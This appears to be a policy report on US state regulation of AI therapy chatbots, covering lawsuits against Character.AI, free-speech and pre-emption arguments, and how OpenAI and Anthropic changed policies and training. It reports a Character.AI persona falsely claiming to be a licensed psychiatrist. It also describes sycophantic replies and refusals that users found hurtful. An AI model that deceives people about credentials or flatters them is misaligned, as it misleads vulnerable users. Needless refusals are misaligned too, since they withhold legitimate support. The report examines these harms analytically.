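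Texas, Kentucky and Pennsylvania have each acted against Character.AI under a different legal theory, and the theory a state uses affects how easily it could take similar action over ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

In August 2025, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced an investigation under the state's deceptive trade practices law into whether Meta AI Studio and Character.AI had misleadingly marketed themselves as mental health tools (Texas Attorney General, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children*, 2025). The state sent both companies civil investigative demands (Ticong, *Meta, Character.AI Accused of Misleading Kids With AI Tools 'Disguised as Therapy'*, 2025). These demands require companies to hand over information but are not findings of wrongdoing.

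Kentucky sued Character.AI and its two founders in January 2026, mainly over harm to children. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) described the suit as the first any state had brought over chatbot harm. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) mentions self-titled "psychologists" and "therapists" that advise minors without any professional degree, but as one item in a list that also includes sexual content, drugs and self-harm. The state wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits from the conduct, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. A state can bring a consumer protection suit like this over a dangerous product even if the product is never presented as a therapist, so this is the approach it could most easily adapt to a general-purpose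 assistant.

Pennsylvania's case most closely resembles enforcement of a therapy ban. In February 2026 the state began taking complaints by form, hotline and email about bots that might be practicing a profession without a license, and created a 12-member task force to review the complaints, according to the Shapiro Administration. An investigator then made a Character.AI account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose "Emilie", described on the site as a doctor of psychiatry. He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie brought up depression and offered to book an assessment. When asked whether it could judge if medication would help, the character replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It later claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid license number.

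The State Board of Medicine sued the company on May 1. The board argues in Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) that the company practices medicine unlawfully by letting a character claim to be a licensed doctor while talking with the public. The state's Medical Practice Act allows the board to seek an injunction without showing that anyone was hurt. The case is therefore much simpler than a suit over a death, where a family has to prove what the chatbot caused. According to Health Law Advisor, the board asked the court to order the company to stop. Granting that request would not impose a fine.

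Character.AI can argue that Emilie is fictional. The Consumer Federation of America found that the site's most popular therapist character carried a small warning that it was neither a real person nor a licensed professional. But the warning disappeared after the first few messages, and the character told users the opposite.

The lawsuit didn't quickly change the rest of the industry. About a month after the state announced it, White got false license numbers from five other sites, including Talkie and Replika. However, a month is a short time to rebuild a product, and a pending case puts less pressure on companies than a court order.

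Character.AI has since entered bankruptcy, and the Illinois attorney general has sought protections for consumers in that case. Bankruptcy law generally lets a state keep pursuing an order to stop illegal conduct, but a state seeking money has to wait with the other creditors. Character.AI is the company states have pursued most, so its bankruptcy makes it a poor test of whether large penalties deter companies.

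### What has reached general-purpose assistants

No state appears to have penalized the maker of a general-purpose assistant for providing therapy or posing as a therapist. The closest thing to a warning came in December 2025, when 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government. They asked the companies, which included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for stronger safeguards against sycophancy (agreeing with users too readily) and against replies that feed delusions. Because the letter concerned how the systems respond to vulnerable people, a company could not satisfy it just by adding a disclaimer that its assistant is not a clinician.

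A private lawsuit addresses unlicensed practice more directly. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reported that the suit accuses ChatGPT of violating California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health struggles. If a court accepted that theory, a company could be liable for the advice itself, whatever its assistant said about credentials. But the claim is only an allegation, and a private suit doesn't show that any regulator agrees with it.

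Regulators have practical reasons not to start with ChatGPT. "Emilie" claimed a license number that an investigator could check in minutes. In a case against ChatGPT, the state would have to prove that an ordinary supportive conversation was therapy, against a company that can afford to appeal for years. If the state lost, other companies could cite the ruling as precedent.

### Whether therapy is protected speech

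Talk therapy consists almost entirely of words, so a company could argue that a ban on AI therapy violates the First Amendment. No court appears to have ruled on such a challenge to the Illinois or Nevada law. Two Supreme Court decisions would be central to any such case.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned a California law on notices at pregnancy centers that opposed abortion. Lower courts had treated "professional speech" as a separate category that states could regulate more freely, but the Supreme Court refused to recognize such a category. It still allowed states to regulate professional conduct that involves speech only incidentally, as malpractice law and informed-consent rules do, and to require some factual disclosures.

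In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Court applied this reasoning to therapy. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor who works only through conversation, challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, which covers attempts to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court held that the law, as applied to Chiles, regulated speech based on viewpoint because it let counselors support a client's identity but not help the client try to change it. The lower courts therefore should have examined the law much more strictly.

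A company challenging the Illinois act would build on both cases. It would argue that:

1. therapy delivered in words is speech, even if the state calls it treatment;
2. the act depends on what a conversation is about, because an AI may discuss recipes with anyone but may not try to improve a user's mental health;
3. a law that restricts speech because of its content must usually serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary;
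4. Illinois bans careful and reckless products alike, while Utah protects users with disclosures and privacy rules.

The company's best argument is at the fourth step, because Utah already has a less restrictive law. A state would have to explain why disclosure isn't enough, perhaps with evidence that people follow bad advice even when they know it comes from AI.

Illinois would argue that its act regulates who may practice a profession, without favoring any viewpoint. *Chiles* concerned what a licensed counselor could say to a client, and nobody in that case disputed that Colorado could require the license. A later federal appeals ruling gives states some support. Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* reported that the Third Circuit upheld New Jersey's requirement that out-of-state doctors get a state license before consulting patients there by video or phone.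 The court found that the rule fits a centuries-old tradition of regulating medicine and does not trigger strict First Amendment scrutiny, even though those consultations also consist of talk.

This ruling isn't binding in Illinois or Nevada, which are in other circuits. The cases also differ because an out-of-state doctor can apply for a New Jersey license, but software cannot apply for one in Illinois, and a licensed therapist there may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Illinois could reply that it also refuses licenses to people without a degree, and that a machine is just another unqualified applicant.

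Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's replies are anyone's speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss the Setzer family's case against Character.AI on free speech grounds. The judge was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage, which left the company free to argue the point again. The Consumer Federation of America overstated the ruling by describing it as affirming that First Amendment rights do not attach to a chatbot's outputs.

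Companies can argue that their assistants' replies are protected speech because the companies choose what their models learn and which replies to prefer, much as an editor chooses what a newspaper prints. Users also have a right to receive information, even if a machine has no right to speak. States can respond that nobody at the company chose the words "my PA license number is PS306189", and that a program which predicts text expresses no opinion. The more control a company claims over its assistant's replies to win the free speech argument, the harder it becomes to deny responsibility for them in an injury suit.

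Representation rules are much safer from legal challenge than service bans, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims, such as a false statement that a product holds a license. A company that runs a role-playing site could still argue that its characters are fiction and make no commercial claim.

Rules that force a chatbot to identify itself as AI or to give a crisis line number raise the question from *NIFLA* more directly, because they compel speech. In that case, the Court also rejected a requirement that unlicensed centers post a notice saying so, because it found the notice burdensome and the state's evidence of a problem weak. States now have chat logs in which bots claim to be licensed, and a short message on a screen is less burdensome than the large multilingual notices California required. Courts will probably uphold such rules if the required messages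 are short and factual.

The constitutional argument also affects how courts will read the word "improve" in the Illinois act. Courts prefer interpretations that avoid serious constitutional problems. A ban on selling unlicensed treatment for depression resembles ordinary licensing, but a ban on any conversation that makes someone feel better would restrict an enormous amount of speech. A court therefore has a good reason to reject the broader reading without striking down the act. This approach would benefit general-purpose assistants most and therapy apps least.

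### Whether federal law can override the bans

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state AI laws, but an executive order alone can't, so President Trump's December 2025 order worked indirectly. It told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a bill that would replace many state rules with a national standard. Its proposed exceptions included state child safety laws, but not laws that protect adults from AI therapists.

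The task force does not appear to have sued over a therapy ban. It would need a legal ground, such as the First Amendment or the rule that states may not unduly burden interstate commerce. The interstate commerce argument would be difficult to make because a company can obey Illinois's law without changing what it offers elsewhere, as the therapy app Ash did by blocking users in the state.

Supporters of pre-emption argue that a company with one product can't sensibly follow 50 definitions of therapy, and that small companies suffer most because they can't afford the lawyers. Existing laws give some evidence for the first point, since the same wellbeing feature could be self-help in Illinois, illegal in Nevada and a regulated mental health chatbot in Utah. Supporters also argue that one large state should not set the rules for AI, which is a national industry.

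States reply that they have always licensed therapists and that no federal board would take over. If Congress removed the state rules without replacing them, a fake psychologist would face only general laws on fraud and injury. Differences between state laws also have some value while nobody knows which approach works, because researchers can compare Utah with Illinois only if both laws remain in force.

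Congress has so far been reluctant to override state AI laws, and no statute that would displace the therapy bans appears to have passed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Pressure from the administration has continued. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), AI executives met Trump in Washington on September 30, 2026, the day Newsom vetoed SB 903, and endorsed a federal approach that favors industry self-regulation over government oversight.

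A federal bill, the CHATBOT Act, would instead forbid companies nationwide to imply that a chatbot holds a license in health care, law, accounting or several other professions, according to Alston & Bird (2026). Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced it in March 2026. The bill targets the conduct alleged in Pennsylvania, but as described, it would not stop a chatbot from treating depression if the chatbot claimed no license.

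Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an older federal law, already limits what states can do. It generally protects online services from liability for content that other people provide, so a company could use it to defend a bot that a user named "Therapist" and wrote instructions for. The Consumer Federation of America argued that the protection doesn't apply, because the company's model writes the replies and the user controls little beyond the greeting. Its test with the character described as unlicensed supports that argument, since the bot's false claim to a license didn't come from anything the user wrote. The defense is weaker still for an ordinary conversation with ChatGPT, where no third party wrote a character.

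Even a broad pre-emption law might leave much of this enforcement in place. If Congress displaced only laws written specifically for AI, Nevada would lose its product ban and California would lose AB 489. Pennsylvania could continue its suit, because the Medical Practice Act applies to anyone who practices medicine without a license. Illinois could try to defend part of its act the same way, since the act's general ban covers unlicensed people as well as software.

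## What AI companies have changed, and why

No state appears to have ordered a company to change its product under a therapy ban, but several products have changed since the bans passed. A therapy app stopped serving Illinois, and OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their usage policies and trained their models to handle distress better. The bans may not explain all of these changes, since most apply worldwide and the companies also faced lawsuits, news reports and new crisis laws in the same months.

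A company can respond to pressure over mental health conversations in at least eight ways. The table shows what each would mean for someone in Chicago who tells an AI system that they feel depressed.

| Response | What the person would notice |
|---|---|
| Leaving the state | The service no longer works in Chicago |
| Changing the marketing | The website stops mentioning therapy |
| Changing the terms of use | New rules limit what users and business customers may do |
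| Adding a disclaimer | The system states that it is not a clinician |
| Refusing | The system declines to discuss the depression |
| Referring | The system suggests a crisis line, a clinician or a friend |
| Rerouting | A different model writes the reply |
| Retraining | The same system gives a different reply |

A company can change its marketing and terms without changing how its assistant replies. In late 2025, many people read a sentence in OpenAI's policy and wrongly concluded that ChatGPT had stopped giving medical advice.

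### Ash leaves Illinois

The startup Slingshot AI launched its app Ash on July 22, 2025. Its press release, *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* (2025), announced $93 million in total funding and 50,000 test users. Ten days later, Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act. Because the act forbids advertising therapy as well as providing it, a product with "therapy" in its slogan had almost no defense.

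By August 14, Ash was blocking people in Illinois. Its message said that the state was "currently figuring out how to set policies around services like Ash" and that the company would not operate there in the meantime, Rinehart reported. By late September, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday, the company was instead blaming "misguided legislation" for banning apps like Ash while leaving alone the "unregulated chatbots it intended to regulate", and urging users to email their legislators.

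Ash's maker was probably right that the act does not cover most conversations with ChatGPT. Its account of what the legislators intended is less convincing, because the act's backers talked mostly about products presented or sold as therapy, which describes Ash better than it describes ChatGPT. The company also competes with general-purpose assistants, so it had a commercial reason to complain about them.

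The company has described Ash differently elsewhere. A document on the Food and Drug Administration's website includes a disclaimer that Ash "isn't designed to treat, track or diagnose disorders" and is not for emergencies, and it refers users to 988 for those. The document also lists, as a design principle, that the app does not claim a license or professional title. Those statements would help Ash comply with a representation rule like Tennessee's. They would help much less in Illinois, where the state could argue that the disclaimer contradicts the slogan.

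Slingshot gave up relatively few potential users by leaving Illinois, where only about 4 percent of Americans live. OpenAI would lose far more by doing the same, because it would also have to cut off everyone in the state who uses ChatGPT for coding, homework or business.

### Earkick changes its label

Earkick, the app with the cartoon panda, stayed in Illinois and changed its marketing. Its founders at first avoided calling the panda a therapist. According to Newsday, the company adopted the word after users wrote it in their reviews, so that the app would show up in searches. In September 2025, Earkick dropped its therapy and medical terms again.

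Earkick made the change several weeks after the Illinois act took effect, so the act is a plausible cause. But the change also came about a week before the Associated Press published its story, and a reporter's questions may have prompted it. Nothing suggests that the panda chatbot's conversations changed along with its label. The app already had a button for calling a trusted person in a crisis, and the chatbot already nudged users toward a therapist if their mental health got worse.

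### OpenAI's rule on licensed advice

A new version of OpenAI's usage policy, effective October 29, 2025, prohibited using the company's services for "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The policy did not mention therapy, but every state licenses therapists, so tailored treatment for depression would fit the description.

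Posts on LinkedIn soon claimed that ChatGPT could no longer give medical or legal advice. The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reported that OpenAI said the claim was false and the model's behaviour had not changed. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI team, wrote that ChatGPT had "never been a substitute for professional advice" but would keep helping people understand legal and health information. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) found that some lawyers had celebrated the supposed ban too early, since ChatGPT still drafted contracts for anyone who asked. The law firm Baker Donelson told its clients that people could still ask for legal, medical and financial advice.

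People who believed the rumor confused a rule for users with an instruction to the model. If a woman had asked ChatGPT for a plan to overcome her panic attacks, it would have written one, even though OpenAI's 2025 policy, read literally, barred her from using the service to get tailored advice without a clinician.

In that situation the rule mainly protects OpenAI. Brenda Leong, a lawyer who works on AI, told Bloomberg Government that the company wanted to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as possible. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, said a malpractice claim usually needs something like an agreement to give advice, which the policy disclaims. Oliver Roberts, another lawyer, thought OpenAI might countersue a user for breaking its terms, but doubted anyone knew whether the wording would hold up in court.

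These lawyers were discussing legal advice, where software companies have relied on disclaimers for longer. LegalZoom, which prepares legal documents for a fee, tells customers at the start of its terms of service that it is not a law firm. But when South Carolina's Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that LegalZoom was not practicing law, it did so because the software filled in forms with the customers' own answers. An assistant that writes a treatment plan does much more than fill in a form. A therapy regulator would probably also look at the conversation itself, whatever the terms of use said.

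OpenAI said it made the October update to create one set of policies for all its products. The wording also predated the rumor, as it was already in a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) printed on October 3, almost four weeks before it took effect.

The company has since narrowed the rule. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give other people tailored advice requiring a license, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The rule no longer bars the woman with panic attacks from asking for help, but it still bars someone from publishing a customized bot called "Therapist" to treat other people's anxiety.

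The 2026 version also forbids users to "state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials". This closely resembles the representation rules in Nevada, California and Tennessee. But OpenAI's summary of the changes, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), mentions neither therapy nor any state. It says only that the company clarified "requirements for high-stakes uses", its protections for children and its rules on other subjects.

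Both versions of the policy apply to OpenAI's users and customers. If ChatGPT told someone it was a licensed counselor without being asked to play one, no user would have broken the policy, and preventing such claims would still depend on how OpenAI trains the model.

### Anthropic's rule on treating mental health conditions

Anthropic gives its customers more detailed instructions. Its latest *Usage Policy* classifies "assessing, diagnosing, or treating a mental health condition" as a high-risk use. The company announced this version on October 8, 2026, to take effect on November 12, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

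For such uses, a qualified person must review each recommendation before it reaches anyone who might rely on it, and must have the authority to change it. That person needs a license if the law requires one for the underlying work. The recipient must also be told clearly that AI produced the advice.

Anthropic's contract terms come close to a service ban for companies that build on Claude, even in states that have passed no law. If a startup built an app on Claude to treat depression, a clinician could review a written plan once a week but could hardly approve every suggestion in a live conversation. The terms are still looser than the Illinois act, which makes no exception for supervised conversations.

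Anthropic's policy exempts general information, help understanding a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given, and "wellness content", such as education on sleep or stress. It therefore doesn't require a clinician for a stress-management course built on Claude. Illinois's self-help exemption depends on whether a product purports to offer therapy, whereas Anthropic's depends on what the content is and whether it applies to one person's circumstances. Anthropic also tells customers to follow local law where it is stricter, so the startup must still work out whether its app is legal in Illinois.

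The policy is less clear about people who use Claude for themselves. It applies to "anyone" who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation, and its definition of users includes individuals. Read literally, the policy would require a clinician to check Claude's answer before someone asking about their own depression could see it, but that can't be what the company means. Anthropic said in a 2025 update that the high-risk rules apply when a model's output is "consumer-facing", which suggests they are meant for businesses serving customers. OpenAI avoids the problem in its newest wording by referring to tools that advise "others".

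Anthropic had these requirements before the therapy bans, so the bans did not prompt them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) took effect that June with a section on high-risk uses, almost a year before Utah passed the earliest of the state laws. Another archived Anthropic policy required businesses to have a professional qualified in the field review content before it went to consumers.

### Health products that disclaim treatment

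In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which can use a person's medical records and data from apps such as Apple Health to explain test results or help them prepare for an appointment. The company estimated that more than 230 million people a week already asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. It said the product was designed to support medical care and was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

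Claude has similar features, which let subscribers connect lab results, health records and data from wearable devices. The law firm Epstein Becker Green compared the two companies' terms and found that both disclaim liability for the accuracy of health-related answers and state that their products are not for diagnosis or treatment. Neither company sells its health product as therapy.

The disclaimers only partly cover the Illinois definition of therapy. They rule out services to "diagnose" or "treat", but the definition also includes services to "improve" someone's mental health, which a product meant to support health could still do. The disclaimers offer even less protection under Utah's reasonable-person test, because a user whose linked records include a diagnosis of depression might well expect help managing it.

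The bans probably did not prompt this wording. Under federal law, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, so health companies had a reason to say their products were for neither long before any state restricted AI therapy.

### How OpenAI retrained ChatGPT

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, all from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practiced in 60 countries.

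OpenAI described a five-step process in which staff defined the kinds of harm, measured how often they occurred, had outside experts check the definitions, changed the model and the product, and measured again. During this process, staff wrote detailed guides, which the company calls taxonomies, describing what sensitive conversations look like and how the model should and shouldn't answer. Some clinicians wrote ideal replies for the model to learn from. Others reviewed more than 1,800 replies and compared the new model's replies with those of earlier models.

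The company reported three kinds of results.

| Subject | Fall in unwanted replies in real use, compared with GPT-5 in August | Fall in unwanted replies as judged by clinicians, compared with the older GPT-4o | Score on an automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

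All three measures improved, but the automated tests showed the largest gains. In those tests, failures on psychosis and mania fell from 73 percent to 8 percent, a drop of almost 90 percent, while the clinicians saw a drop of 39 percent. The two figures use different earlier models as baselines, which may explain part of the gap. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time, when random verdicts would agree about half the time.

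OpenAI wrote both the standards and the automated tests, so the scores mainly show that the model follows the company's rules more closely. They do not measure whether users recovered or sought care. The failure rates, however, are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose conversations in which the model was likely to fail.

Two sample replies show the company's aim. In one, a user says they would rather talk to AI than to real people. The model thanks them, says its aim is to add to the good things people give them rather than replace those people, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. In the other, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model tells them that nothing outside them can steal their thoughts. It then leads them through a grounding exercise of breathing slowly and naming things they can see and touch, and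 suggests contacting a professional, a friend or the 988 line.

A therapist might use the same exercise with an anxious client, so OpenAI was training ChatGPT to do more of what Illinois could call improving someone's mental health. The company also wrote that ChatGPT can offer people a "supportive space" to process their feelings. A lawyer worried mainly about Nevada's ban on implying that an AI can give professional care would probably have cut that phrase.

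With the update, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and began rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Rerouting lets a company concentrate its safety work on fewer models, but a person who chose a particular model may get a reply from a different one at a very personal moment.

OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, the document setting out how its models should behave. Under the new text, models should respect users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may stem from distress, and watch for indirect signs of suicide risk. The company said these were longstanding goals that it was making more explicit. It released a further version in autumn 2026. *Noteikti mākslīgā intelekta jaunie noteikumi* (2026), a Latvian news report from nra.lv, described that version as setting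 limits on behaviour and a clear chain of command.

Some of this work addressed failures that OpenAI had admitted. In an earlier post, the company said ChatGPT had sometimes produced content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the conversation was. The company also wanted its safeguards to stay reliable in long conversations. By October it estimated that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong.

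OpenAI extended that work in 2026 by adding safety notes, which carry warning signs of self-harm or harm to others from one chat to the next. OpenAI reports that in its internal tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes. That result matters commercially because a company is more likely to keep a safety feature that ordinary users don't notice.

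### How Anthropic prepares Claude for a crisis

In December 2025, Anthropic described how it handles sensitive conversations. It gives Claude instructions on them before each chat begins, and it trains the model by rewarding appropriate answers. A classifier also scans conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thoughts. When it finds them, a banner offers the user a chat with a trained person, a helpline or local resources, drawn from a network that covers more than 170 countries. The classifier also flags fiction about suicide, so people writing it may see the banner too.

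Anthropic tested how its models respond to suicide and self-harm in three ways. In the simplest test, the model answered a single message from someone clearly at risk. In another, it held a longer conversation in which the user gradually revealed more. The hardest test used real conversations that users had shared with the company, in which older versions of Claude had sometimes responded badly. The newer model had to take over partway through, treating the earlier replies as its own.

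| Share of appropriate responses | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a troubled conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 was nearly perfect on single messages but failed almost half of the longer conversations, so a company that tested only single messages would have missed most of the problem. The newer models did much better, although Opus 4.5 still responded inappropriately in about one in seven of the longer conversations. Anthropic ran all these tests without Claude's usual instructions, so the results reflect the model's behaviour more than the finished product's.

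This approach hardly relied on refusal. Opus 4.5 refused 0.075 percent of harmless requests on these subjects, such as questions about suicide prevention research. In the longer conversations, Anthropic counted both refusing too readily and sharing too much as failures.

The company had less success with sycophancy. When models took over older conversations in which Claude may have been too agreeable, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more but found that users could experience this as excessive, so it reduced the tendency in Opus. This made Opus more pleasant and probably less likely to challenge a bad idea. The trade-off matters for more than politeness, because excessive agreement is a large part of what the Raine family alleges against ChatGPT.

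Anthropic later studied about 639,000 of its users' conversations from March and April 2026, and reported that Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. It had trained Opus 4.7 on invented relationship disputes, and the improvement carried over to other subjects.

Anthropic has also published a formal protocol for suicide and self-harm, which states that Claude "is not designed as a therapist" and is not meant to diagnose, provide therapy or recommend treatment. It also says that Claude should remain supportive after a referral, because helping people feel heard and less alone is part of stabilizing a crisis. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that Claude offered crisis resources when its testers signaled self-harm.

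### Google, Meta and Character.AI

Google, Meta and Character.AI faced much of the same pressure, including the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry. None of them appears to have withdrawn an assistant from Illinois or Nevada.

Character.AI relied on a disclaimer that vanished after a few messages. Character.AI and Meta could have dealt with their therapist characters' false claims more directly by training their models to stop claiming to hold licenses, or by blocking those characters. Illinois's social workers complained about an abusive reply from Google's Gemini, and a disclaimer would not have prevented that reply.

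### Did the bans cause these changes?

A change is good evidence that a therapy ban influenced a company if the company made it after the ban, made it only in that state and gave the ban as its reason. Few changes meet all three conditions, and each condition can be misleading. A company may follow one state's law everywhere because a single product is cheaper to run. It may also not mention a law or lawsuit that affected its decision, because lawyers could quote the admission in court.

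Two other clues are whether the change makes the system less like a therapist, as a therapy ban would encourage, and whether a company's document repeats unusual wording from a statute.

| Change | Date | Where it applies | Reason the company gave | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash blocks users | By August 14, 2025 | Illinois | Uncertainty over Illinois policy | The Illinois act |
| Earkick drops therapy terms | September 2025 | Everywhere | None reported | Therapy bans or press attention |
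| OpenAI retrains ChatGPT | October 3, 2025 | Worldwide | Better replies to people in distress | Company research, press reports and lawsuits |
| OpenAI restricts licensed advice | October 29, 2025 | Worldwide | One policy for all products | Legal liability in general |
| Anthropic sets rules for high-risk uses | By June 2024 | Worldwide | Higher risk of harm | Not the therapy bans |
| Anthropic publishes a crisis protocol | December 2025 or later | Worldwide | User safety | California's SB 243 |
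| Anthropic reduces sycophancy in relationship advice | 2026 | Worldwide | Findings from its own users | Company research |
| OpenAI forbids claims that AI holds credentials | November 20, 2026 | Worldwide | Clearer rules for high-stakes uses | Possibly representation rules |

Only Ash's withdrawal clearly resulted from a therapy ban. It came within two weeks of the law and affected one state, and the company named Illinois as the reason.

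The retraining of ChatGPT is harder to explain because several possible causes came close together. Illinois's law took effect on August 1, 2025, the Raine lawsuit became public later that month, the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry followed in September, and OpenAI updated the model on October 3. But according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company had already announced at GPT-5's launch in early August that it was working on better tests and safeguards for mental and emotional distress. The Raine lawsuit therefore cannot have started the work, and the Illinois law, signed only days before the launch, almost certainly did not, though either could have sped it up.

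The content of the update also suggests that it was not a response to the therapy bans. If OpenAI had wanted to avoid the Illinois or Nevada law, it would have had reason to make ChatGPT refuse, or at least quickly refer people to a clinician. Instead, it trained the model to stay in the conversation and respond more skillfully, which fits the pressure from lawsuits and crisis laws much better.

When more families sued OpenAI, the company asked people to reserve judgment until the facts emerged in court. In the same post, it described how it was improving the way it trains ChatGPT to respond to distress. This shows that OpenAI sees its safety work as part of its answer to the lawsuits, though it is not an admission that they caused the improvements.

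Anthropic's protocol provides the best evidence that a state law influenced a general-purpose assistant, but that law is California's SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots. The Decoder's *California passes first U.S. law regulating AI companion chatbots* (2025) reported that the governor signed it on October 13, 2025. The law's crisis duty calls for "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". Anthropic's protocol has a section headed "Evidence-based Methods", in which the company promises "evidence-based methods for evaluating" how specific and imminent a suicide risk is. The protocol also links to the company's December 2025 post, so this version dates from that month or later.

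The protocol doesn't mention any law, and Anthropic may have followed the California wording as a precaution, without accepting that Claude is a companion chatbot. Some of what the protocol describes also predates SB 243. Anthropic had been testing Claude for sycophancy since 2022, and its models had responded well to single messages about suicide before the law passed.

It is less clear whether state laws prompted the clause on credentials in OpenAI's newest policy. OpenAI added it after several states had adopted representation rules, and it uses similar language. But Pennsylvania had also sued Character.AI over a fake psychiatrist by then, and a ban on false credentials is an obvious rule for any company to adopt.

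There appears to be no documented case of a general-purpose assistant replying differently to people in Illinois or Nevada because of a therapy ban. The current usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic mention neither state. Anthropic's crisis banner already shows different helplines in different countries, so the company could vary its product by location. It also publishes the standing instructions it gives Claude on Claude.ai, where a special rule for Illinois would be hard to hide, but a company could build such a rule into a classifier without announcing it. Researchers could test for this by sending the same messages many times from accounts in Chicago and in Indianapolis, in neighbouring Indiana, and comparing how often each group received a refusal, a disclaimer or a referral.

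## What refusals, disclaimers and referrals do to users

Refusals, disclaimers and referrals make an assistant look less like a therapist, so a company worried about the therapy bans has a reason to use them. The companies' own tests don't show whether these responses also help users. Independent researchers have started to examine this, but they have studied what chatbots write much more than what people do afterwards.

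### How people experience a refusal

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian et al., 2026) surveyed 32 people who used AI for mental health support and 21 mental health workers, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the workers. Its definition of refusal covered both flat statements that the system can't help and softer replies that steer the conversation elsewhere. Thirteen of the 32 users had received a refusal while seeking support.

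Interviewed users often felt a refusal as a loss of support. One man remarked that a single drink now made him tired, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and he should see a doctor. He felt watched and no longer thought it was on his side. A woman who had talked to ChatGPT about a parent's death said she felt ashamed when a chatbot told her she had brought up something inappropriate. She still preferred blunt refusals to soft ones, because they at least let her tell that she had set off a safety rule.

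The professionals worried about people who already feel hopeless. One thought such a person would conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me." Most of the professionals still supported sending users to human care, because nobody can predict how someone in a crisis will take a chatbot's reply. One user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center, was angry when ChatGPT told him to get help but later decided it had been right.

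Both groups rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The professionals averaged 4.07 and the users 3.64, where 4 is neutral. The gap could easily be due to chance, because the groups were small and the ratings varied widely. The examples also came from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences. So although the study is good evidence of how a refusal can hurt someone, it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

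The wording of a refusal seems to matter. The woman who had felt ashamed was happier with Replika, a companion app whose refusal message includes the phrase "still learning how to talk about this topic." This wording attributes the refusal to the software rather than the user.

### When a safety reflex interrupts treatment

Some treatments work by keeping a person in contact with something distressing. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, the patient relives a traumatic memory in detail with a therapist and learns that the distress is bearable. If the therapist soothes the patient at the worst moment, the patient may instead learn that they couldn't bear it without help. Cognitive restructuring, used in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), asks a client to question a belief such as "I ruin everything" and find a more balanced one. The client never tests the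 belief if the therapist changes the subject whenever it becomes distressing to discuss.

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for this kind of interruption: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.5 122B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model replied to 250 moments from synthetic exposure therapy conversations, and three other AI models scored the replies. Anthropic, Alibaba and Google have since released newer models.

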